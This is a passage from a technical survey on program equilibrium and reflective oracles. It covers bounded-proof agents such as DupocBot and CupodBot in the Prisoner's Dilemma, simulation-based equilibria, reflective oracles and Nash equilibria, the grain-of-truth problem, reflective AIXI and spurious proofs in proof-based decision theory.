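To apply the theorem to two copies of DupocBot(k), let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the agent cooperates. The system can prove this from the agent's code, so the theorem's assumption holds with f(k) = k, which grows much faster than log k. Both agents therefore cooperate for every k above the threshold.

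This is a program equilibrium, as it was for unlimited FairBots, because DupocBot(k) is unexploitable too.

Critch extends the result to agents that share no code. Let G be an increasing function. An agent Aₖ is G-fair if the system proves that Aₖ cooperates whenever there is a proof of length at most k + G(ℓ) that its opponent cooperates with it, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, then for any two kinds of G-fair agent there is a threshold such that they cooperate when both their values of k exceed it, even if those values differ.

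The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because a proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent. Suppose one agent has a limit of 1,000 characters and the other 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Writing down the second limit takes about 10,000 binary digits, which is more than the first agent could otherwise read. The second agent's code must contain this number, so an allowance that grows with code length makes room for it. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough.

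G-fairness specifies only when an agent must cooperate, so CooperateBot is also G-fair, although any opponent can exploit it. The definition also doesn't require cooperation with an agent that would cooperate but whose code is too complex for a short proof of this, and DupocBot(k) defects against such an agent.

### A threshold without a number

The theorem shows that a threshold exists without giving a usable value for it. Levine lists its size as an open problem, asking how long the shortest proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem can be when the assumption has a proof of k symbols. An explicit polynomial bound would, in Levine's words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

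Exhaustive search could not reach even a modest threshold. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and each further character multiplies the number by 50. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ strings a second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds to check them all. Most useful proofs are also longer than 100 characters.

Critch, Dennis and Russell reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If two DupocBots check the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Proof-finding software also uses heuristics instead of alphabetical order. The three researchers conjecture that two DupocBots could cooperate in this way on an ordinary computer. They leave building them, and finding out how much their code could differ, as an open problem.

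This reply is convincing for opponents whose proofs a programmer can anticipate. Reordering the search helps less against unfamiliar opponents, and not at all when there is no proof to find. Against DefectBot, a reordered search still has to go through every string before it gives up. The agent could stop early if it found a proof that the opponent defects, but for some opponents there is no short proof of either cooperation or defection.

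### Agents that defect only on proof

Critch, Dennis and Russell also study DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. CupodBot defects only against opponents that defect, so it never exploits anyone. One might expect two CupodBots to cooperate, since neither seems to have a way to start defecting.

For large k, two copies of CupodBot(k) both defect. A proof of at most k characters that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy would make it defect, so the bounded Löb theorem applies with defection in place of cooperation. CupodBot, which cooperates by default, therefore does worse against its copy than DupocBot, which defects by default. Critch, Dennis and Russell infer that an institution should adopt DupocBot-like policies before it opens its inner workings to others. This inference relies on an analogy,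 because few institutions act on proofs about one another's rules.

Another agent, CIMCIC(k), cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The theorem shows that two such agents cooperate with each other and with DupocBot, even though each agent's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Similar results hold when the agents choose partly at random. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Then for large k both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

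The theorem does not determine the outcome when neither cooperation nor defection is self-fulfilling. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but could not prove it. They also left open the outcome of CupodBot's match against CIMCIC and whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proof search.

### A concrete proof system

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of the match between DupocBot and CupodBot by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Critch, Dennis and Russell had rejected the argument that the agents, being mirror images, must make opposite moves. Their reason was that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the agents does not swap them inside the proof checker, so one action could have shorter proofs than the other.

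The new system, S, is PA with two extra constants, one for each action. An extra axiom makes one constant equal to 0 and the other equal to 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

DupocBot(k) looks for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". Swapping the actions turns this sentence into "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is what CupodBot(k) tries to prove. So the searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible because S proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The naive prediction that both searches run out is correct in this match for every k. This argument does not apply to systems that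 treat the actions differently.

Duclaux and colleagues formalise all of this in about 159,000 lines of Lean 4. Language models wrote most of the code, and Lean's kernel has checked it. About 96,000 lines deal with the length of a proof that another proof exists. Earlier work assumed that this length is proportional to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in S it is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the original proof's length, which is enough for the bounded Löb theorem because k eventually outgrows every power of log k.

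A bound of this kind is little help in estimating practical thresholds, because (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³². The resources actually needed may grow much more slowly, but no one has shown that they do.

The formalisation also corrected a published result about DIMCID(k), an agent that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large k, DIMCID defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates. Defection is self-fulfilling because a proof that DIMCID defects makes the "if" part false and so also proves the conditional. This result settles DIMCID's match against DupocBot, in which both defect.

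### Outcomes that depend on the length of a proof

The outcome of some matches depends on whether one agent can prove that another agent's proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot(k), which defects only if it proves that its opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. This requires a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails.

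Whether such a proof exists is related to an open question in logic. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string of at most n symbols, but such a proof is exponentially long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of Con(n) in S needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Nobody knows whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If DupocBot(k) found its proof, S would prove Con(n) for some n just below k in little more than k symbols. If DupocBot's proof exists, both agents cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

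Duclaux and colleagues examine all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. They determine the outcomes of 69 pairings and show that the outcomes of the other nine depend on proof lengths in this way.

They also build a limited PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot as intended. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with a copy of itself again depends on proof lengths. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the opponent does so only because its own proof search fails.

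The unlimited PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1 for this check. Duclaux and colleagues write that limited agents have no stronger system available, but this is true only because all their programs use S. Suppose PrudentBot ran its second search in S plus the axiom "S is consistent". A short proof would then show, for all k at once, that DupocBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The bounded Löb theorem should then give mutual cooperation, much as Löb's theorem does for the unlimited agents.

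The table shows the main outcomes in S for large k.

| Match | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect |
| CIMCIC and either CIMCIC or DupocBot | Both cooperate |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| DupocBot and DIMCID | Both defect |
| DupocBot and PrudentBot, with both of PrudentBot's searches in S | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on proof lengths |
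| CupodBot and CIMCIC | Both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates, depending on proof lengths |

### Partial information about the opponent

Real agents seldom see one another's full code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also study programs that receive a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. For each possible opponent, their version of DupocBot tries to prove that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates if the opponents for which it finds a proof have a total probability of at least α, a number that measures its caution. This version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one for which it found no proof.

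Partial information supports cooperation only if it reveals something about behaviour. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

Simulations with eight programs varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity was removed by the information programs received. When programs learned about an opponent's behaviour and required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up cooperating. When programs required 50% confidence, removing 14% of the uncertainty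 was enough for cooperation, while programs that required certainty needed full information.

These percentages apply only to the eight programs chosen. They also depend on the assumption that the short proofs in two unsettled pairings do not exist. If those proofs do exist, populations still reach full cooperation when programs have enough information, but there is no longer a single threshold.

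### Simulation instead of proof

Programs can also cooperate without proofs if they simulate each other and stop simulating at random. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

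When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, because some program in it eventually cooperates without running a simulation. Each program above it in the chain copies this move, so both players cooperate.

The expected running time is easy to calculate. The player's own program always runs, a first simulation runs with probability 1 − ε, a second with probability (1 − ε)², and so on. The expected number of runs is therefore

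1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.01, this is 100 runs, and the chance of needing more than 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. This count excludes the simulated program's own work, so simulating DupocBot(k) still means running its whole search.

The program gives up a little to DefectBot, because it cooperates outright with probability ε. With the payoffs used so far, DefectBot averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε against it. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability q averages

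1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, this is highest at q = 1, where it equals 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, it equals 2 for every q. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever ε is positive and at most 1/2. This upper limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which mutual cooperation yields 3 and exploiting a cooperator yields 4, so the limit is 2/3.

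With ε = 0.01, DefectBot gets 1.02 and the simulating program gets 0.99, whereas mutual defection would give each 1. DupocBot never loses even this much, but it needs an unknown and possibly enormous k. Simulation also works on opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. However, like FairBot, the simulating program cooperates with CooperateBot.

The proof-based and simulation-based approaches are compatible. Oesterheld proves, ignoring limits on proof length, that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. The simulating program either copies DupocBot's move or cooperates outright, so PA proves that it cooperates if DupocBot does. DupocBot cooperates if PA proves that the simulating program does, so mutual cooperation follows by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot.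 PrudentBot must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ ≤ 1 − ε.

Simulation may never finish when there are three players. A program that stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, the expected number of simulations grows at every level, and the chance that the process ever finishes is ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε = 0.01.

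Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids the explosion in the number of simulations but can make it impossible to punish the right player. If a simulated opponent defects, it may be defecting unprovoked or punishing the third player for defecting first.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players with one or more numbers removed from the start of the sequence, which gives every simulation a smaller count. The depth of simulation therefore can't exceed the original count, and the program can see the whole history of simulated moves.

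With shared random numbers, these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on them, which nearly matches what Tennenholtz proved for programs that compare code. Without shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues obtain a similar result only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' moves, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. They also prove that in other games, simulation without shared random numbers cannot reach every outcome that comparing code can. Exactly which outcomes it can reach is still unknown.

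## Reflective oracles: idealised agents that assign probabilities to one another

FairBots can cooperate because the prediction that both will cooperate is self-fulfilling. In some other games, no definite prediction is self-fulfilling, because one player gains by acting as predicted and the other by doing the opposite. The players can still predict each other if their predictions are probabilities. A reflective oracle is an imagined device that makes such predictions consistent. It answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle.

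### Matching pennies and the halting oracle

In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each choose heads or tails. Even wins if the choices match, and Odd wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code and consult a halting oracle. Such a player can predict any ordinary program by checking that it halts and then running it. But *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that it cannot in general predict another player that has the same oracle.

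To see why, suppose a program R used the halting oracle, always halted, and correctly predicted every player that halts, including players with the oracle. Even could run R on Odd's code and choose the side that R predicts. Odd could run R on Even's code and choose the opposite side. Both players would halt, because R does, so R would be right about both. Even's choice would then both match Odd's and differ from it, so no such R can exist.

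A second-level oracle would let Even predict Odd if Odd has only a halting oracle, but Odd could not then predict Even. Stronger oracles of this kind don't help, because two players cannot each be a level above the other.

Classical game theory avoids the difficulty by letting players randomise. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for each player to choose heads with probability 1/2. But the theory starts from a list of players and treats them as separate from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could treat its opponent as an ordinary part of its environment, like a rock or a cloud.

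### What a reflective oracle answers

Consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle O as they run. A query to O consists of such a program M and a fraction p from 0 to 1, and it asks whether M prints 1 with a probability above p. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M prints 1 with a probability above p, O answers yes with certainty.
- If M prints 0 with a probability above 1 − p, O answers no with certainty.

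These are M's probabilities when M consults O. In every other case, O may answer yes, no, or choose between them at random with any probability. Its random choices are independent, even when a program repeats a query.

If M is certain to print 0 or 1, O's answer is unconstrained only when M prints 1 with probability exactly p. If M may run for ever, O's answer can be unconstrained over a range of p. Suppose M prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. O must answer yes for every p below 0.3 and no for every p above 0.5, and its answer is unconstrained from 0.3 to 0.5.

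*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which O's answers must switch from yes to no at a single value of p. If the switch comes at 0.45, O in effect treats M as a program that prints 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55, dividing the probability that M never halts between the two outputs.

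### A program that does the opposite of the answer

The proof that no program computes coherent credences used a program d that printed the opposite of what its own forecast favoured. The version of d used here asks O whether d prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if O answers yes and 1 if O answers no.

Let x be the probability that O answers yes, so that d prints 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, d would print 1 with probability above 1/2, so O would have to answer yes with probability 1, contradicting x < 1/2. If x were above 1/2, d would print 0 with probability above 1/2, so O would have to answer no with probability 1, contradicting x > 1/2. Therefore x = 1/2, and every reflective oracle answers this query yes or no with equal probability.

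The value of x depends on the threshold in the query. If the program instead asks whether it prints 1 with probability above 0.3, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7, and the program prints 1 with probability exactly 0.3.

A logical inductor's credence of about 1/2 in the corresponding sentence is provisional, because the output is already determined. With a reflective oracle, d's output is random, so 1/2 is the true probability.

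### Existence by a fixed point

To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues treat consistency as a fixed point. They start with an arbitrary guess at the probability that O answers yes to each query and the probability that each program prints 1. They then define which revisions of the guess are acceptable.

The revision updates a program's probability based on its next step. If that step is a coin toss, the new probability is the average of the guessed probabilities for the two ways the program could continue. If it is a query, the average is weighted by the guessed probability of each answer. For a query about M and p, the new answer is yes if the guessed probability for M is above p, and no if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability of answering yes is acceptable.

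A reflective oracle corresponds to a guess that is one of its own acceptable revisions. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. Kakutani's theorem generalises Brouwer's, which Garrabrant and colleagues used to find prices, to cases where each point has a set of acceptable revisions. The set must have no gaps, so O must be free to randomise. If O had to give a definite yes or no when the probabilities are equal, there would be no fixed point for d.

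Paul Christiano had already developed this kind of argument for credences over sentences, in a 2013 draft with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They add a symbol for the credence function P to the language, so that sentences can refer to P. They require that if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, P gives credence 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b".

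Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to this, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying within any given margin of 0.3, but it assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3 and 0.7 to P(G) being 0.3 or more.

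*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, a 2013 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The language can describe its own credences to any precision as long as P is not always certain of their exact values. The fixed-point argument shows that such a P exists but gives no way to compute it. *How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth and gives some sentences only a range of probabilities.

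### Uncomputable, but not a halting oracle

No program can compute the probabilities with which a reflective oracle O answers yes. Let M be an ordinary program that tosses no coins and consults no oracle. When O is asked whether M prints 1 with probability above 1/2, it answers yes with certainty if M prints 1, and no with certainty if M prints 0. A program that computed O's answer probabilities to within 1/4 could separate the programs that print 1 from those that print 0. No program can do this, for the same reason that no program can compute a completion of PA. Anything that could compute the answer probabilities could also compute some completion of PA.

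Fallenstein and colleagues' proof gives no method for approximating a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give one in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, where they show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all queries and builds a table of answer probabilities. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.

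To test a table, the program runs each M in those queries for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle and allowing for the rounding. The table fails if it gives the wrong answer to a query that these runs settle. If it passes, the program looks for a table at stage k + 1 that adds a query and changes the earlier entries only slightly. If every such table fails, the program goes back a stage and tries another table.

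The search can always continue, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the program returns to it only finitely many times, and the entries converge. But the program cannot determine which return to a stage is the last.

Leike and colleagues infer that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose a program could solve it using the limit-computable oracle. It could then compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle would answer yes to a query about the program's own output, and print the opposite. Its output would not be random, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and the answer would be wrong. This cannot happen because the oracle answers some queries at random, which limits the information a program can get from it.

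### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent that simulated an environment containing a similar agent might never finish, so Fallenstein and colleagues replace the simulation with a single query. Suppose the agent has two actions, 1 and 0, with expected utilities u₁ and u₀ between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that prints 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

The probability that E prints 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle O whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise its answer, which does no harm.

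In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1, a loss 0, and heads be action 1. Suppose Even chooses heads with probability x and Odd with probability y. Heads is worth y to Even and tails 1 − y, so Even's program E prints 1 with probability y. Heads is worth 1 − x to Odd and tails x, so Odd's program prints 1 with probability 1 − x. Even therefore chooses heads if y is above 1/2, and Odd chooses heads if x is below 1/2. If y were above 1/2, x would be 1, which would make y equal to 0. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0, which would make y equal to 1. So y is 1/2, and similar reasoning gives x = 1/2. Neither program tosses a coin to choose its action, and all the randomness in their choices comes from the oracle.

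Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the same holds in every game with finitely many players and actions. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the agents' queries. For every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

These agents use causal decision theory, which compares actions while holding the other players' behaviour fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always scores higher on this comparison, so the agents defect, even against copies of themselves. Unlike FairBots, they do not benefit from access to the opponent's code, because they ignore any effect their choice has on the opponent's prediction.

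### The grain of truth problem

So far the players have known each other's programs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who start with only a prior over each other's strategies can learn to play an equilibrium. In their theorem, the players repeat a game forever, and each acts optimally given its beliefs, which it updates as it observes the others' moves. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that every player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Play then eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

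The condition is easy to meet in small examples. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect for ever. The class also includes the strategy that never defects first. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, its best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect for ever. This reply is in the same class, so two such players each have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues note that adding tit for tat breaks the condition, because a player's best reply may then be outside the class.

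Adding the missing reply to the class changes the opponent's prior and so the opponent's best reply, which may now be missing too. Starting with all computable strategies doesn't help, because the best reply to a mixture of them all can be uncomputable.

Other results suggested that no rich class would work. In 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

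- Players learn to predict each other.
- The class contains simple variants of its members, such as those that swap the names of two actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
- Every player has a nearly best reply within the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. They shifted the payoffs of games like matching pennies by small random amounts. A rational player randomises only if both actions seem exactly equally good, and a random shift almost certainly prevents this. But if the players don't randomise, they cannot both predict each other and play well, because either player would exploit a correct prediction of the other's action.

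Leike and colleagues use the class of all strategies that programs can compute with one shared reflective oracle. Some of these programs may never produce a move, but the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible moves, so every program yields a complete strategy. A program with the oracle can also compute a mixture of all these strategies, then find a best reply to that mixture by querying the oracle to compare actions. The best reply is therefore also in the class.

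Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class fails the third condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle indicates for the tth program on the list. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list. If it is in position t, the contrary strategy always makes a different move from it in round t.

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply here because programs must be able to compute the payoffs with the oracle's help. Only countably many payoffs meet this condition, so a random real number almost certainly does not. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can adjust how it completes the non-halting programs in the players' priors until two actions have exactly equal value. This is a legitimate way around the theorem, but it makes the players' randomising depend on the oracle's choices as well as on their observations.

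According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They give a proof for known repeated games. If every player uses the mixture as its prior about the others, then with probability 1 play eventually stays close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next round end up choosing heads and tails with roughly equal probability.

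### Games the players do not know

A grain of truth is not enough if the players must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. Even repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Odd always chooses heads, so Even wins two thirds of the rounds and Odd one third. Odd could win every round by choosing tails, tails, heads. But each player's prior assigns high probability to receiving a reward of 0 for ever after any departure from its current pattern, so neither player experiments and discovers that this is wrong.

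Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes players experiment. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Occasionally it picks one in which an untried action is best. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in every computable game. The players need not know at first that other players exist. They may still be wrong about situations that never arise, because they get no evidence about those.

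### AIXI and its own hypotheses

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. It considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and gives each one weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. AIXI updates these weights on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over its whole future.

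AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's behaviour in this way, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. When two AIXI agents meet, their priors therefore lack a grain of truth, and the usual guarantees that their predictions improve don't apply.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that accepts actions within ε of the best is. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that the exact agent may be as hard to compute as anything a second-level oracle can decide. Ties are one source of difficulty. If two actions have equal value, successive estimates can keep switching which one ranks higher, so guesses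 at the better action may never converge.

Reflective AIXI considers every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute, and such a program can also compute reflective AIXI itself. It breaks ties between actions by consulting the oracle, which may randomise. Since some reflective oracle is limit-computable, a program can make a series of guesses that converge to reflective AIXI's action probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than anyone has shown for the original AIXI, and they see it as a reason to take the reflective version more seriously.

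They also examine a simpler idea: having AIXI predict its own actions together with its observations, without any oracle. The predictor they use can fail in an environment where each observation just copies the latest action. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes consistently confident that the next observation will be a copy. But an adversary chooses these sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would produce one itself.

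Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main limitation. In particular, they say it is unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent can also be uncertain about its own future actions. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that looks one step ahead and predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Their results assumed that the agent's real strategy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies for which this assumption holds. They compare such an agent to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

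Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them in a single prior over "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its environment. The agent's own action can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Simpler universes get more weight, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents because the same code can describe both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment.

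This can change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent believes that, whichever move it makes, its opponent will make the same move with probability s. Cooperating then yields 2s on average, and defecting yields 3(1 − s) + s, or 3 − 2s. Cooperating is better if s is above 3/4, as it is against an exact copy, where s is 1. An agent that considers the two moves unrelated still defects.

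Meulemans and colleagues call the resulting stable state a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs about how its actions relate to everything else. They prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if the agents have a grain of truth. Such equilibria allow but do not guarantee mutual cooperation between copies, which no Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game allows. The cooperation comes from agents treating their own actions as evidence, since the causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues also have a reflective oracle but defect.

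To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which predicts universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

### The oracle selects the equilibrium

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both choose heads or both choose tails, and 0 otherwise. By the same calculation as for matching pennies, each player chooses heads if the other is more likely than not to do so. With the players' code and payoffs unchanged, one reflective oracle makes both choose heads, another makes both choose tails, and a third makes both randomise equally, which halves their average payoff.

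The players also need to share the oracle. If one player's oracle led to heads and the other's to tails, each would be certain of a match, but their choices would differ. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a common oracle is critical and hard to justify. They find the assumption most reasonable for an agent that predicts itself. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

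This weakens the claim that reflective oracles provide a foundation for game theory. Their existence shows that rational agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but not how separate agents would arrive at the same beliefs. Limit computability doesn't solve the problem, because the program of Leike and colleagues can try its tables in any order, and a different order can lead to a different oracle, so two players who ran the search separately would first have to agree on the order.

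### Approximation without a rate

Leike and colleagues say that a program can approximate their agents arbitrarily closely. This is true in the limit, but no program can compute how long the search must run before its answers reach a given accuracy, as is also the case with limit-computable credences. At stage k, the table also treats any program that needs more than k steps as one that may never halt, so the table's answers about slow opponents may be arbitrary.

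The search also takes a lot of computation. At stage 10 each entry has 1,025 possible values, so there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for just ten queries. The search doesn't have to try them all, but Leike and colleagues give no bound on how many it must try.

Small games don't need the endless search. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries about programs that consult the oracle only on those same queries, at most B times each. They construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives answers that are reflective on all n queries. For two programs that each consult the oracle at most once, the game has six players, and any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can supply the oracle's answers. A bounded agent could use this method if it knew in advance which programs it might meet. The learning theorems require answers about every program, which no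 finite game provides.

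## Choosing actions with and without an oracle

To choose between actions, an agent must work out what would happen if it took each one. This is hard for an agent that can reason about its own program, because the program will take only one of the actions. Any statement that begins "if I take" one of the others has a false "if" part, which makes the whole statement true in classical logic. An agent that acts on proofs can therefore prove that a good action would yield nothing, and reject it for that reason. A halting oracle allows a simple fix. Without one, an agent can learn what its actions yield by facing similar choices repeatedly, but it has no guarantee about any single choice.

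### Choosing by proof

The idealised rule comes from attempts to formalise updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In the simplest version, the agent is a program A that outputs an action, and its environment is a program U that runs A and outputs a payoff. A has the code of both programs. For each action a, it looks for a payoff u such that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if A takes a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

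*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that nobody has to tell A where it appears in U, because the proofs identify this. Suppose U makes A play the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. PA can prove that A gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so A should cooperate. The causal agents with a reflective oracle defect in the same situation.

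*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) works through a much easier problem in which the rule can fail. A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the payoff is the amount it takes. A searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays x and taking the $10 pays y, where x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

This agent takes the $5. Let M be the sentence "if A takes the $5, the payoff is 5, and if A takes the $10, the payoff is 0".

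1. Suppose PA proves M. Then A finds a proof that favours the $5, and takes it.
2. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of M is true. The second half is true as well, because A does not take the $10.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves M, then M".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves M, and A takes the $5.

Every step is valid. M is true, but only because A takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The same thing happens to an agent with a limited search if the limit is large enough.

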